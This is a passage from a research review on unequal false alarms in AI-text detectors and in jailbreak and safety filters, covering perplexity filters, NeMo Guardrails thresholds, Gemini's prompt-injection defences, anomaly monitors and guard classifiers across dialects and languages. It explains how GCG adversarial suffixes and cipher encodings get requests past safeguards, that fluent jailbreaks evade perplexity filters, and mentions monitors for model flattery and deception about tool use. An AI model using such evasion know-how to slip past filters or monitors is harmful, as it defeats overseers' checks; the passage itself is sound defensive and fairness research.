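*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) also held the questions constant. It used essays on banning smoking in restaurants and on the importance of part-time jobs, written by 2,569 people, all but 73 of them Asian learners of English. Binoculars was 94.8% accurate for people learning English as a foreign language and 89.8% accurate for native speakers, after adjustment for other characteristics.

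The accuracy figures mainly measure how well Binoculars catches imitations of learners and of native speakers, because about 92% of the texts behind each figure are machine-written. For every two essays by a person, the dataset has 24 by language models imitating a writer of the same kind. The figures don't measure how often Binoculars wrongly flags either group, so they only appear to reverse the usual claim.

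### English learners in American schools

The largest comparison of writer groups is by Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English-language learners. The groups are better matched than in the 2023 comparison because all the pupils attended school in the same country and wrote the same kind of essay. The match is still inexact because some of the learners' essays came from a separate collection of only learners' writing.

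The researchers set each detector's threshold so that its two kinds of error were about equally common on a sample of human and AI essays. They then used logistic regression to estimate how sex, race, learner status and family income affected errors, holding perplexity and length constant. They treated an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of the regression's explanatory power. Of 64 combinations of detector and characteristic, 12 met both conditions. Four of the 12 concerned learner status, and in all four the detector was more likely to flag learners.

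The table shows those four detectors and the three best at recognising AI essays. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI essay above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap is the average result for learners minus the average for other pupils, before any adjustment.

| Detector | Method | AUROC | Gap against learners | Meaningful effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
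| Desklib | Trained classifier | 0.994 | 0.001 | No |
| Glimpse | Likelihood | 0.948 | 0.047 | No |
| Binoculars | Likelihood | 0.907 | 0.010 | No |
| BiScope (Essay) | Trained on likelihood signals | 0.805 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Ghostbuster | Likelihood | 0.667 | 0.143 | Yes |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | Trained classifier | 0.477 | 0.180 | Yes |
| ZipPy | Text compression | 0.262 | 0.135 | Yes |

The three large gaps came from weak detectors, two of which did worse than guessing on these essays. The three best detectors had gaps between 0.001 and 0.047. Across all 16, the regression tended to predict errors less well for detectors that were better at recognising AI text (a correlation of −0.49). Stowe and colleagues suggest from this that better detectors may be less biased. This evidence is indirect, because the regression also uses perplexity and length, so how well it predicts errors doesn't depend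 only on bias between groups.

The regression holds perplexity and length constant, so it leaves out any part of the gap that arises because learners' writing is predictable. Matching texts on mean surprisal would hide the bias in an audit in much the same way. Even with this adjustment, ten of the 16 detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners, and two were significantly less likely to. Something other than average predictability must contribute, although the effect was small in most cases.

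### Sex, race and income

For the other characteristics, Stowe and colleagues found no consistent direction of effect. Income accounted for five of the 12 meaningful effects. Ghostbuster and a detector called E5 were more likely to flag pupils from poorer families, while three versions of BiScope were more likely to flag pupils from better-off ones. The three versions share a method, and some of their results are strongly correlated, so they are weaker evidence than three independent detectors would be.

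The only meaningful effect involving sex was that the MAGE version of DeTeCtive was more likely to flag girls. Two meaningful effects involved race. E5 flagged White pupils more often than non-White pupils. RADAR did too in the unadjusted figures, but the adjusted estimate was higher for non-White pupils.

Dividing pupils into White and non-White conceals larger differences. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag essays by Black pupils. However, in a 2023 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers were twice as likely to say so as White or Latino teenagers. These findings can both be true, because a teacher can accuse a pupil without using a detector, or can treat the same flag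 differently depending on the pupil.

Stowe and colleagues also report that seven detectors were more likely to flag non-White learners, while only one was more likely to flag White learners. Part of this contrast probably comes from sample size. The data contain 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size is much harder to detect among White learners. Among White learners, only the MAGE version of DeTeCtive showed a significant gap, with an excess of 0.10 for boys from poorer families. Its excess for non-White learners was 0.15 to 0.16.

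Three human judges with experience in detecting AI-made media tried to tell human essays from AI continuations. Their results showed no significant differences by group, but their accuracy was only 45% to 53%.

### Dialect and age

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human writing from 41 groups, defined by characteristics such as dialect, age and race. The researchers work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. Three of the detectors, Desklib, E5 and RADAR, are trained classifiers. The fourth, ZipPy, checks how well a text compresses alongside known AI text, a rough substitute for perplexity. All four ran at their default thresholds.

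The paper reports recall, which for human-written text is the share that a detector correctly accepts as human. The table converts Desklib's recall into false positive rates.

| Human-written text | Flagged by Desklib |
|---|---|
| School essays by pupils who are not English learners | 15% |
| School essays by English learners | 23% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% |
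| Short texts in SAE | 65% |
| Text messages in Singaporean English | 74% |
| Tweets in AAVE | 80% |

Desklib flagged AAVE more often than SAE, but it also flagged most of the SAE texts, probably because all the dialect samples are so short. The samples come from different collections and are not matched on length or topic, so the gap of 15 percentage points cannot be attributed to dialect alone. ZipPy flagged only 1% to 2% of texts in each dialect but about 80% of the school essays. For each of the other two detectors, the published dialect figures cannot all be correct. RADAR's precision and recall on AAVE, for example, imply that it classified more AI texts as human than the sample contains.

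Low perplexity probably does not explain Desklib's treatment of AAVE, because AAVE is less predictable to language models than SAE. The classifier may instead have been trained mainly on standard written English, with few examples of human writing in AAVE, though the study did not test this.

Desklib's false positive rate on blogs rose with age, from 8% for teenagers to 12%, 14% and 20% for bloggers in their twenties, thirties and forties. If other detectors behave the same way, age could explain part of the gap between TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders in the 2023 comparison.

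Desklib's results for English learners also show how much the threshold matters. At the default setting, its false positive rate was 8 percentage points higher for learners than for other pupils. Stowe and colleagues used essays from an overlapping collection and found a gap of only 0.001 for Desklib. The most likely reason is that they calibrated the threshold on school essays. Their precision and recall figures imply that Desklib flagged only about 2% of human essays in the calibration test, compared with 15% or more at the default setting. A school that keeps the default may therefore create a gap that it could largely avoid by using a different threshold.

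### Autistic writers

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* compares 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums. A classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the others.

The likely-autistic posts were shorter, and this detector flags short posts more often. After the researchers adjusted for length, perplexity and several other features, the odds of a flag were still 1.25 times as high for the likely-autistic posts (95% confidence interval about 1.09 to 1.42). They then cut every post to exactly 300 words, discarding shorter ones. The detector flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the others, and the odds ratio rose to 1.50. Neither length nor perplexity explains the gap. The likely-autistic posts had slightly higher perplexity than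 the others, which should have made them look more human.

The comparison is less exact for topic and identity. The researchers chose general forums with similar first-person stories and requests for advice, but they did not match individual posts by subject. They inferred whether writers were autistic from the forum they posted in, so each group probably contains some people who belong in the other. Random mistakes would tend to make a real difference look smaller. A difference in subject matter could make it look larger or smaller.

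The low false positive rates are also weak evidence about other kinds of writing. A RoBERTa classifier of the same type flagged 93% of the academic documents in *Style as a Confound*. The study of autistic writers tested only one detector, and an old one, so it is evidence that these writers can face more false alarms, but it does not show that they do with current products.

### Commercial detectors

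Commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes on average than the free ones tested in many of these studies. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching AI passages. The table gives the lowest and highest false positive rates across six genres.

| Detector | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
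|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| GPTZero | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31% | 78% |

These rates may be too favourable because the researchers chose the threshold for each genre that best separated human from AI passages in the same data they used to measure the errors. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and few customers would set a separate threshold for each genre. When the researchers used fixed thresholds instead, Pangram still had very few false positives on medium and long passages.

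The genres were news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. They did not include student essays, where false accusations are a particular concern, and the main results compare genres rather than groups of writers. As shown earlier, a low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported in 2023 that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is plausible given how detectors often behave on short texts, but Turnitin was testing its own product.

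### Where the claim holds today

The evidence of bias is strongest for second-language writers of English, but it no longer applies equally to every detector. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, and Ghostbuster and other weak detectors have large gaps on school essays. With calibrated thresholds, Desklib, Binoculars and Glimpse had gaps of 0.001 to 0.047 on school essays. Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI have low average error rates, which is encouraging but doesn't show that second-language students face the same low rates. The Czech detectors showed no consistent bias, so the claim needs testing before it is extended to other languages.

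There is some evidence that particular trained classifiers wrongly flag speakers of AAVE and autistic writers more often than other writers, but the texts compared were not fully matched. The evidence on sex, race and income does not support a general claim that detectors further disadvantage groups that are already disadvantaged, though a particular detector may do so.

Low perplexity is still a good explanation for some of the false alarms in 2023, but a poor one for Plagramme's errors on the TOEFL essays, Desklib's on AAVE, or the GPT-2 classifier's on autistic writers' posts. Replacing a perplexity score with a trained classifier therefore does not guarantee equal treatment of different groups of writers.

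## Filters that flag surprising or unusual prompts

Several teams have measured how often perplexity filters meant to catch jailbreaks flag ordinary prompts, but nobody appears to have published separate rates for different groups of writers. Any estimate of how often a filter wrongly flags a group's prompts therefore has to combine evidence about the group's writing with the thresholds that developers choose.

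### Why machine-made attack strings have high perplexity

Developers aimed these filters mainly at attacks like greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. At each step, it tries replacing tokens in the string and keeps a replacement that makes the target model more likely to comply. Because GCG can use any token in the vocabulary and its search doesn't reward readable text, the string usually ends up as a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code.

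Language models assign very low probability to tokens chosen without regard to the ones before them. If a program picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the string's expected mean surprisal under any language model would be at least ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 50,000. Attack strings are not completely random, and the readable request before them lowers the prompt's average surprisal, but these prompts still score far above normal prose.

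Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt that could plausibly work as an attack scored above 200. Fluent jailbreaks generally pass perplexity filters, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Plain, windowed and length-adjusted filters

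A plain filter computes one perplexity for the whole prompt, which works when the attack string makes up much of the text. Suppose ordinary words have a mean surprisal of 3 and a 20-token attack string has a mean of 9. If the string follows a 15-token request, the overall mean is 6.43 and the perplexity is about 620. In a message with 180 ordinary tokens, the overall mean is only 3.6 and the perplexity is about 37, which is not unusual. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so it would still find a stretch with a perplexity of about 8,100.

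Jain and colleagues tested a basic filter that flagged any prompt with a higher perplexity than every request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. It let through at most 1% of GCG attacks, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average and 11% with one model. They considered it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless requests, but thought the filter could be useful if flagged prompts went on to other defences.

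The false positive rate was probably so high because AdvBench requests resemble one another. They are short English commands, so none is very surprising. Ordinary instructions vary more in topic and format, and many are more surprising than any AdvBench request.

Alon and Kamfonas tested about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring prompts were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, symbols, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are longer, because the program adds a string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

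They compared the methods with the F2 score, which rewards catching attacks more than avoiding false alarms:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. The two-number classifier caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts in the test set. Its F2 scores, 99.1% for these attacks and 94.2% with human-written jailbreaks included, imply a single false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.

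The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for the plain filter. Its F2 score of 91.6% at a threshold of 1,000 means that it flagged at most about 165 ordinary prompts, or 0.6% of them. At a threshold of 400, the limit is about 1%. Alon and Kamfonas describe the plain filter's false positives as a significant problem, and even a rate of 0.6% can be a problem when attacks are rare. In their test set, 165 false alarms would have been almost a third of all flags. In everyday traffic, where GCG attacks are presumably much rarer, nearly every flag could be wrong.

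The classifier raised only one false alarm, but its training and test prompts came from the same collections and attack program. Adding length as a feature mainly protects people who send short, odd messages. A long message in code or in a language that GPT-2 handles badly has both features the classifier learned to associate with attacks.

### NeMo Guardrails

The two NVIDIA perplexity rules described earlier are part of NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding checks to chatbots. Both use GPT-2 Large, released in 2019. The table gives their default thresholds and NVIDIA's published results.

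| | Perplexity of the beginning or end | Length divided by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a prompt if the value is above | 1,845.65 | 89.79 |
| Attacks caught | 49 of 50 GCG prompts | 31.19% of a mixed set of jailbreaks |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.04% | 7.44% |

NVIDIA set its threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks it used to test the filter, so catching 49 of them was guaranteed and is not independent evidence that the filter works. The 0.04% false alarm rate is more informative, because the ordinary prompts did not determine the threshold. Those prompts came from three collections used in jailbreak research and a set of general instructions called Dolly-15k. The rate amounts to one false alarm in 2,500 prompts, far below the rates that Jain and colleagues found, mainly because NVIDIA based the threshold on attacks, which have very high perplexity, rather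 than on plainly worded requests.

The rule applies only to prompts of more than 20 "words", which NVIDIA defines as strings separated by spaces or other blank characters. This exempts many of the short messages that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas. It may also exempt long messages in Chinese, Japanese or Thai, which are normally written without spaces between words. People writing in these languages would then get fewer false alarms from this rule, but the chatbot would be less protected from attacks in them.

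The length rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, so it can catch jailbreaks written as long instructions in ordinary prose, such as descriptions of a character for the chatbot to play. The median score was 47 for the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and 2.4 for the other prompts. But the two sets of scores overlap, so the default threshold misses more than two-thirds of the jailbreaks.

Predictable writers reach the threshold with shorter prompts. A prompt with a perplexity of 12 reaches it at a length of about 1,080, and one with a perplexity of 20 at about 1,800. If length is measured in characters, these are roughly 180 and 300 English words. The published 7.44% probably overstates the error rate, because NVIDIA found mislabelled examples among the false positives. Many of the false positives also resembled developer instructions rather than user questions.

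NVIDIA's warning about false positives on code and languages other than English applies to both rules. The perplexity rule can flag such text because its perplexity can be high. The reason is less obvious for the length rule, where higher perplexity lowers the score. One possible reason is that GPT-2's tokenizer breaks some scripts into many pieces, which makes their perplexity artificially low. Repetitive code can also be both long and predictable. NVIDIA gives no false positive rates for code or other languages under either rule.

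### Ordinary text with unusual scores

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic, because some content, such as code, is naturally surprising. The Gemini team set its thresholds using a collection of harmless emails. When the target was Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of one kind of machine-made attack without flagging any of those emails. When the target was Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68% and flagged 1% of the emails. Of the window sizes compared, 20 tokens worked best.

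In this design the filter scores an email that the assistant has retrieved, not the user's request. A false alarm can therefore affect both the sender, whose message the assistant refuses to work with because the writing is unusual, and the user, who does not get the summary they asked for. The 1% holds only for emails like those in the collection.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reached a more negative conclusion from a small check on two datasets. Perplexity varied so much between individual texts that any threshold would produce many false positives or miss many attacks. The paper considers perplexity filtering potentially useful alongside other defences but impractical on its own. NVIDIA's figures are compatible with this, since its threshold avoids false alarms by flagging only the most extreme text.

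*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a related filter that uses no language model and flags prompts with too few characters per token. Attackers sometimes disguise a request with a cipher or another encoding, and a tokenizer breaks such text into short pieces because those strings were rare in the text used to build it. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-shifting cipher, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokenizer, 2.92 characters per token, separated about 20,000 English prompts from encoded versions with over 99% accuracy.

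Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter misclassified them as encoded text. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which splits a character in these scripts across several tokens. If the decoded tokens add up to more characters than the original text, the system classifies the script as non-Latin and does not count the low ratio as evidence of a cipher. The main accuracy test used only English prompts, so it does not measure how the filter performs on Latin-alphabet languages that a tokenizer covers poorly.

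English dialects are unlikely to trigger this filter. The AAVE tweets discussed earlier needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. Since a word usually needs at least one token, this would lower characters per token by at most about 7%, from 4.8 to 4.5 in the example.

### How dialect might affect a perplexity filter

Perplexity can be around three times as high for a dialect text as for an SAE text with the same meaning. If an SAE prompt has a perplexity of 50, the dialect version could have a perplexity of 150. That is far below NVIDIA's threshold of 1,845.65, but a developer might set a threshold of 100, just above most ordinary prompts, and the dialect version would then be flagged.

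False alarms come from the most surprising prompts in each group, so their rate depends on the spread of surprisal as well as the average. Suppose the mean surprisal of SAE prompts follows a normal distribution centred on a perplexity of 50, with a standard deviation of 1.08. Then 0.04% of them would exceed NVIDIA's threshold, which matches its published rate. The table applies the same spread to dialect prompts with a higher average. The factors of 1.65 and 3 are close to what Yang measured for AAVE in reasoning problems and tweets.

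| Perplexity threshold | SAE prompts flagged | Dialect prompts flagged, perplexity 1.65 times as high | Dialect prompts flagged, perplexity 3 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 611 | 1% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 1,846 | 0.04% | 0.19% | 1.0% |

On these assumptions, dialect speakers whose prompts had three times the perplexity would face about 25 times as many false alarms at NVIDIA's threshold, though 99% of their prompts would still pass. At the lowest threshold, the filter would flag more than a quarter of their prompts.

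The bottom row depends heavily on the assumed spread. NVIDIA's few false positives may be code, lists or web addresses rather than unusually surprising prose. If SAE prose had a standard deviation of 0.5, tripling its perplexity would push fewer than one prompt in a million past 1,845.65, so dialect would hardly matter at that threshold. The top row is less sensitive to such extremes, but both rows are calculations rather than measurements of a real filter.

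A developer could settle the question by running a filter on harmless prompts from speakers of several dialects. The nearest published test compares languages. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Adding a perplexity score to a trained safety classifier raised the share of these conversations flagged from 0% to 10.9%, although the combined monitor flagged only 1% of harmless conversations of the kind used in training. A monitor calibrated to a low false alarm rate can therefore far exceed that rate in another language, but the test included no text written by Swahili speakers.

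### Likelihood responds more to style than to topic

A harmful prompt differs from a harmless one mainly in what it asks for, whereas a dialect changes how a person asks. Researchers who study unusual text call a change in meaning or category a *semantic shift*, and a change in style or domain that leaves the categories the same a *background shift* (*Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, 2023). For a classifier that sorts customer messages into complaints and orders, a job application would be a semantic shift, and a complaint in unfamiliar slang would be a background shift.

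*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared a text's likelihood under a language model with a classifier's confidence in its answer as ways to detect out-of-distribution text. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, likelihood was consistently better at detecting background shifts and worse at detecting semantic shifts.

This result is awkward for perplexity filters, which are meant to find harmful requests rather than unfamiliar styles. It does not mean that likelihood ignores meaning or that every dialect counts as a large background shift. The datasets differed in domain and style, and the study did not compare groups of writers.

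*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) proposes correcting the likelihood with a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted examples so that it learns general background patterns but little of the meaning. Dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's cancels the part that both models treat alike. Like LLaDA-Guard's subtraction, this could in principle remove a penalty for dialect, but only if the dialect lowers both likelihoods equally.

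### Anomaly scores and the Mahalanobis distance

Anomaly monitors can compare texts using a model's embeddings (lists of numbers that each summarise a text) or hidden states (the model's internal activations as it processes a text).

A common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $z$ be the list of numbers for the new text, $\mu$ the average for normal texts, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

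$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a difference if normal prompts rarely differ in that way. Suppose a model represents each prompt with two uncorrelated numbers that average zero among normal prompts. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 4. A prompt at (0, 6) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 6/4 = 1.5. A prompt at (4, 0) is closer to the average in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4/1 = 4.

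If the two numbers are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of normal prompts. The monitor would then pass the prompt at (0, 6) and flag the one at (4, 0). Suppose the first number reflects dialect, and a group missing from the normal collection averages 3 on it but is otherwise the same as everyone else. The monitor would flag about 55% of that group's harmless prompts.

Including the group in the normal collection changes the collection's average and spread, so a small group can look anomalous largely because it is small. The distance of the group's average prompt falls from 3 to about 2.4 if the group supplies 5% of the collection, and to about 0.8 if it supplies half.

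Feng and colleagues tried to catch failures that a safety classifier's training data did not cover, such as extreme flattery and deception about the use of software tools. They calculated the mean and covariance of the classifier's last hidden layer on harmless training conversations, then added each conversation's Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's own score. They set every threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations like those in the training data.

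| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal collection | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught 6 percentage points more of the failures but flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. Adding only 20 Swahili examples removed most of these false alarms without reducing the average share of failures caught. The benchmark contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it cannot show whether the added examples also made harmful Swahili look normal, or whether the classifier that raised no false alarms in Swahili would have flagged any harmful conversations in that language.

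### Dialect in hidden states

Language models represent English dialects distinctly, even though the dialects differ from each other much less than Swahili differs from English. Yang trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's hidden state whether a reasoning problem was in AAVE or SAE, and the classifier was at least 99% accurate for each of nine models. The two versions of each problem had the same content, so the classifier could not have relied on topic. When the models read the text one character at a time, accuracy was lower, between 86% and 99.6%.

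This shows only that an anomaly score could pick up dialect. Yang's classifier was built to detect the dialect difference, whereas a Mahalanobis score combines every way in which a text differs from the normal collection. A consistent dialect difference would add most to the score if normal texts varied little in that direction, as they might if nearly all of them were in SAE.

Another of Yang's measurements suggests the effect would be smaller for dialect texts than for Swahili. In the final layer, dialect texts stayed more similar to their SAE versions than did almost all the comparison texts, which included translations and texts with typing errors. But this similarity measure does not adjust for how much normal texts vary, so a small difference on it can still produce a large Mahalanobis distance. An audit would have to compute the monitor's own score on harmless dialect texts. No published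 study seems to have done this for AAVE.

### Thresholds and repeated messages

Mahalanobis distances have no natural cut-off, so developers need some way to calibrate them. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, convert each distance into a p-value by comparing it with the distances of $n$ calibration texts:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration texts at least as far away}}{n+1}.$$

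If 3 of 199 calibration texts are at least as far away as the new one, $p$ is 4/200, or 0.02. A new text from the same source as the calibration texts has at most a 2% chance of getting a p-value of 0.02 or lower. This bound holds even if the distances are not normally distributed, but it does not cover writers who differ from the calibration sample.

Qian and colleagues use the method to recognise new kinds of attack. Their system measures how far incoming prompts are from each known kind, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm if no known kind fits for three steps in a row. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream goes to stricter review. Their tests measured false alarms on streams of known attacks, so the results do not show how often the system would wrongly flag a harmless person.

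If a developer adapted this idea to ordinary users, averaging scores across each person's prompts could make false alarms more unequal, as longer texts do, because one person's prompts share a style. Suppose a writer's prompts score half a standard deviation above average for anomaly. A threshold that flags 1% of typical prompts would flag 3.4% of this writer's. If the monitor instead averaged ten independent prompts, a threshold that flags 1% of typical averages would flag 23% of this writer's.

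### When rare groups look anomalous

The problem is older than language-model monitors. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) point out in *FairOD* that outlier detection is meant to find rare cases, and that this becomes unjust when belonging to a minority is unrelated to the fraud or crime investigators are looking for. They propose a detector designed to flag the same proportion of every group.

*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes how unequal flagging can arise in detectors that compress data and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. A neural network with limited capacity learns the most common patterns first. In a collection of face images, African Americans made up less than 15% of the people but many of the outliers. The paper also suggests other causes, including variation in features irrelevant to the task, such as hats, and incorrect group labels.

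Rarity does not always have this effect. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups with 1,000 members each and the same share of true outliers, then removed up to 80% of one group at random. They called a detector fair if, among people with the same decision-relevant features, its flags did not depend on group or on irrelevant features. This is essentially the absence of differential algorithmic functioning.

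Two of the detectors, an isolation forest and a neural network that compresses data, flagged the thinned-out group too often. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours, flagged the thinned-out group less often and raised more false alarms about the larger one. Members of a sparse group have neighbours that are also in sparse surroundings, so they do not stand out locally.

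But the local outlier factor did badly in another simulation, where some members of the disadvantaged group took on features of the other group. This split the disadvantaged group into many small clusters, which the detector increasingly flagged. A dialect community spread over several regions, ages and online subcultures might form similar clusters. The choice of detector matters for language models because *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes both the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on hidden states. Ding and colleagues' results show that detectors can differ in direction, but they come from simulated data with 15 features, so they do not show which detector would be fairer on text.

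Recent work gives little direct evidence about writers. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, warns that detectors built on large pretrained models may flag normal members of some groups, but it doesn't measure this. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) tries several fairness adjustments on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, and compares people on either side of age 25. It measures whether the detector ranks risky people above others equally well in both groups. Even if it does, false alarms can be unequal, because one group's harmless members can score higher than the other's and so cross a shared threshold more often.

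## Trained safety classifiers: unfamiliar text or learned associations

Some trained safety classifiers also raise more false alarms about particular groups of writers, even though they do not score how predictable a text is. The training data may have included too little of a group's writing for the classifier to judge it reliably. The classifier may also have learned to treat features of that writing, such as dialect spellings, as evidence of harm. Unfamiliarity should cause errors on any unusual text, including text full of typing errors, and these should include missed harm as well as false alarms. A learned association should raise scores only for text with the associated features.

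A classifier can learn such an association even if every label in its training data is correct. Attackers sometimes translate harmful requests into another language to get past a safeguard, so developers may add translated attacks to the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly available guard model, warns that a classifier can then treat the language or script itself as a warning sign. Suppose 50% of the English training examples and 90% of the Swahili ones are harmful. A classifier that learned these proportions would give a Swahili prompt nine times the odds of being unsafe as an English prompt with the same content. If the English prompt has a $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ of 0.20, its odds are 0.25. The Swahili version has odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

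### Toxicity classifiers and AAVE

The oldest evidence concerns toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find rude, abusive or hateful comments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the early findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAVE offensive. That year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets, and all five predicted abuse more often in AAVE than in SAE.

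Biased labels seem to be part of the cause, though tweets in the two dialects may also differ in content. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. A 2022 study by some of the same researchers found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAVE as toxic. In a dataset of 86,000 tweets, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found a correlation of 0.41 between the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAVE and the label "toxic". A classifier trained on the data wrongly flagged 17% of harmless AAVE tweets.

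More recent work finds errors in the same direction. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on AAVE than on SAE at every threshold except the extremes. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions. The best of them raised more false alarms for anger and disgust on AAVE than on general American English, but fewer for joy. GPT-4o-mini missed joy about 3.5 to 4 times as often on AAVE. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain why the models detected anger too often and joy too rarely.

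The two causes can also reinforce each other. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters that developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. Language models are then trained on less of the dialect.

### An audit with paired prompts in five dialects

The most careful recent test of dialect is *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which audited filters for image generators. These filters block a user's written request if the picture would be harmful. The researchers started with 4,616 prompts in SAE, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its SAE original. Both prompts in a pair describe the same picture, so the comparison matches texts on harmfulness, as a test for differential algorithmic functioning requires.

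They tested three text filters:

- NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, gives the probability that a prompt is unsafe and flags it above 0.5.
- LatentGuard flags a prompt if its embedding is close enough to the embedding of any harmful concept on a list.
- OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service for developers, scores text for several categories of harm.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged.

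| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| AAVE | 32.4 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
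| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate nearly tripled on Chicano English and doubled on AAVE, but it hardly changed on Indian English and fell by half on Jamaican English. LatentGuard's rate more than doubled on AAVE and Singaporean English but fell on Indian English. OpenAI's tool flagged at most six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any variety, too few to compare false alarms between dialects. It caught less of the harmful text in dialect, and the largest drop was 4.6 percentage points, on Jamaican English.

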